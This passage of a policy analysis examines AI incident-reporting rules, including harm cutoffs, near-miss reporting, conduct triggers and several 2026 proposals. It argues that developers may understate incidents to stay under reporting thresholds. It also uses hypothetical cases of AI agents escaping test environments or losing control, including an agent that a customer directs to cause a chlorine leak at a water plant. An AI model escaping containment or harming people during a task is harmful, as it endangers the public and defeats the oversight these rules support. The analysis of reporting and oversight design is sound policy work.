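A bunching test can't check how companies apply these words, because "loss of control" has no numeric scale on which cases could cluster. An auditor could instead compare a company's descriptions of incidents with those of readers who don't know when the incidents happened. Suppose a company described 30 of 100 agent incidents as escapes before the law took effect and 10 of 100 afterward. If the readers classified 30 as escapes in the first group and 29 in the second, the drop came from a change in the company's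 wording, not from a change in its systems. This method requires readers who agree with one another, and the two experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot often disagreed about severity.

Some proposals would require reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends this, along with reporting incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Regulators would learn about dangerous failures before anyone was hurt, which is a strong argument for the idea.

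A numerical cutoff for *potential* harm would be a mistake. If an AI agent controls a hospital's drug pumps for ten minutes and changes nothing, the company could estimate that the agent might have killed 200 people or none, depending on how quickly it assumes a nurse would have noticed. A company with that much freedom doesn't need to pick a number just below the cutoff, so understated estimates would often fall far below it, and a test for bunching near the cutoff would miss them.

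### The argument over bright lines

Supporters of a numerical cutoff can point out that it is clear, treats companies equally and keeps trivial reports away from busy officials. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to its reporting portal, California's emergency office (Cal OES) says it wants reporting to be "standardized, and objective."

A numeric cutoff is less clear than it seems, because two careful people can count the same victims and get 47 and 53 serious injuries. It also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since companies that measure damage differently can owe different duties for identical attacks. Clarity and equal treatment both depend more on good counting rules than on the number itself.

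High cutoffs exclude trivial reports, but they also excluded the Hugging Face break-in. CSIS found high casualty or economic thresholds in every US bill it compared. Europe's looser wording did somewhat better on the year's two best-known OpenAI incidents, since the company told the AI Office about Hugging Face but not RubyGems. Two cases aren't much evidence, and RubyGems suggests that incidents can also go unreported under vague duties.

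Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. This moral objection is weak against reporting cutoffs, because a company that injures 49 people can still face lawsuits and prosecution, and California sued OpenAI over incidents that the state hadn't required it to report. The objection is stronger against a cutoff that limits when the government may stop a dangerous model, which is how the draft bill uses its cutoff.

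Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the opposite complaint, that words give too little guidance. It criticizes proposals that would let governments shut down AI systems in an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger," calling these terms "standards of judgment, not measurements." It suggests that companies write down concrete signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment.

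A reporting rule can be clear without requiring anyone to estimate harm. The US vehicle crash order, for example, requires a report when an airbag goes off. An AI law could require a short report whenever a model under test connects to a computer that isn't on a list the developer wrote beforehand. Companies would apply low triggers that outsiders can check, and officials would judge which reports deserve an investigation. The developer could still make the list too generous, but would have to do so before knowing what the model would do.

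### What the 2026 proposals would do to the notch

Anthropic's framework recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, so its reporting duty would keep the cutoffs at 50 people and $1 billion. It is stricter than SB 53 on stolen model weights, because it would make the theft reportable even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control would still be reportable only if someone is injured.

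Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that the company confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft. Politico obtained the confidential text, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its account. According to that account, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

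This would create a new and expensive notch, since losing the right to sell a leading model could cost a company far more than filing a report. The notch would also depend on a forecast, which leaves more room for judgment than a casualty list. The bill gives part of that judgment to evaluators but lets AI companies pay them. Anthropic's own framework warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could assign highly rated evaluators at random, which would be better.

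*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines catastrophic risk using the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Its other triggers would remove the one-injury cutoffs that SB 53 applies to stolen weights and loss of control. Bureau of AI reports that an updated version would add civil penalties for near misses.

California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out on November 18. The Governor of California summarized its advice on reporting as "expand safety incident reporting" but didn't announce a new cutoff. Expansion could mean a lower numerical cutoff, a conduct trigger, or both. Becerra has promised to work on legislation starting in January, and the effect on the notch will depend on that bill.

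The report's proposed shutdown power could make the notch larger. If crossing the cutoff brought a 5% chance of a shutdown that cost the company $1 billion, the expected burden in the decision model would rise from $20 million to $70 million. Incidents up to about $370 million above the cutoff would then be worth understating. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes the power as one for cases where a company refuses to contain its system. Legislators should keep the power limited to those cases, so that a company that reports and contains an incident has little reason to fear a shutdown.

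| Proposal | Effect on cutoffs for reporting |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 | Removes the harm cutoff for certain hacks by models in training or evaluation; leaves 50 people and $1 billion elsewhere |
| GovAI | Removes the need for actual harm, and shrinks the burden of reporting with a safe harbor |
| California's November report | Unclear until there is a bill; a shutdown power could enlarge the notch |
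| Ziosi and colleagues | Better triage and fuller information would leave the existing notches in place |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Keeps 50 people and $1 billion; removes the injury cutoff for stolen weights; adds a notch for blocking models |
| FRONTIER Act | Removes the one-injury cutoffs; keeps 50 people and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk |

The safe harbor that GovAI wants to pilot would protect companies that report early and candidly. In the model, cutting the burden of a report from $20 million to $5 million would halve the range worth understating. The safe harbor shouldn't cover false casualty counts, because it would then protect the understatement it is supposed to discourage.

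Larger fines could also work. Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, though it names no percentage. At 1%, a company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a $200 million fine. A one-in-ten chance of paying it amounts to an expected fine of $20 million, which alone would cancel the modeled gain from understating an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per day. If they accrued at the maximum rate while a report was overdue, they would reach $200 million in about seven months.

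The White House has moved furthest from a fixed numerical cutoff. Hoefer reports that the new White House AI task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Because no minimum harm is set, companies have no cutoff to stay below, but they would have to guess what counts as an incident until Michael defines it.

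### An incident with 45 to 60 people injured

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to disrupt a water treatment plant and then leaves the agent unsupervised. The agent causes a chlorine leak. Hospitals admit 45 people overnight, and another 15 go home after treatment for breathing problems. Nobody dies, and the property damage is small.

On day 12 the developer counts all 45 admitted patients and four of the other 15 as seriously injured, for a total of 49. By day 40, after follow-up examinations, its doctors count eight of the 15, bringing the total to 53. Under SB 53 the developer could file nothing on day 12, and if it never asked about the 15 patients again, it might never learn that it owed a report.

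| Design | Day 12 | Day 40 | How the developer could still avoid a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short report from 10 casualties, full report above 50, with a duty to update | Short report giving 49 | Full report | Count no more than five of the 15 |
| Full report if the range of estimates goes above 50 | Full report giving 45 to 60 | Updated figures, if the law requires them | Declare that at most five of the 15 could be seriously injured |
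| Full report if an AI agent bypasses another organization's security controls | Full report, if the developer accepts that description | No change | Deny that the agent bypassed anything |

The range rule gets the full report to the state soonest. To avoid filing that report, the developer would have to declare on day 12 that at least ten of the 15 patients couldn't have serious injuries. Few doctors would sign such a declaration. The short report is slower, but it would give officials a reason to ask the hospitals about those patients. Defining a serious injury as an overnight admission would settle the count at 45, and the developer would have to file a full report only if hospitals later admitted at least six more patients.

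The conduct rule makes the 15 patients irrelevant. Suppose, however, that the customer gave the agent a former employee's password that still worked. The developer could write that the agent had logged in normally and bypassed no security control. It would then owe no report under that rule, even if all 60 people were seriously injured.
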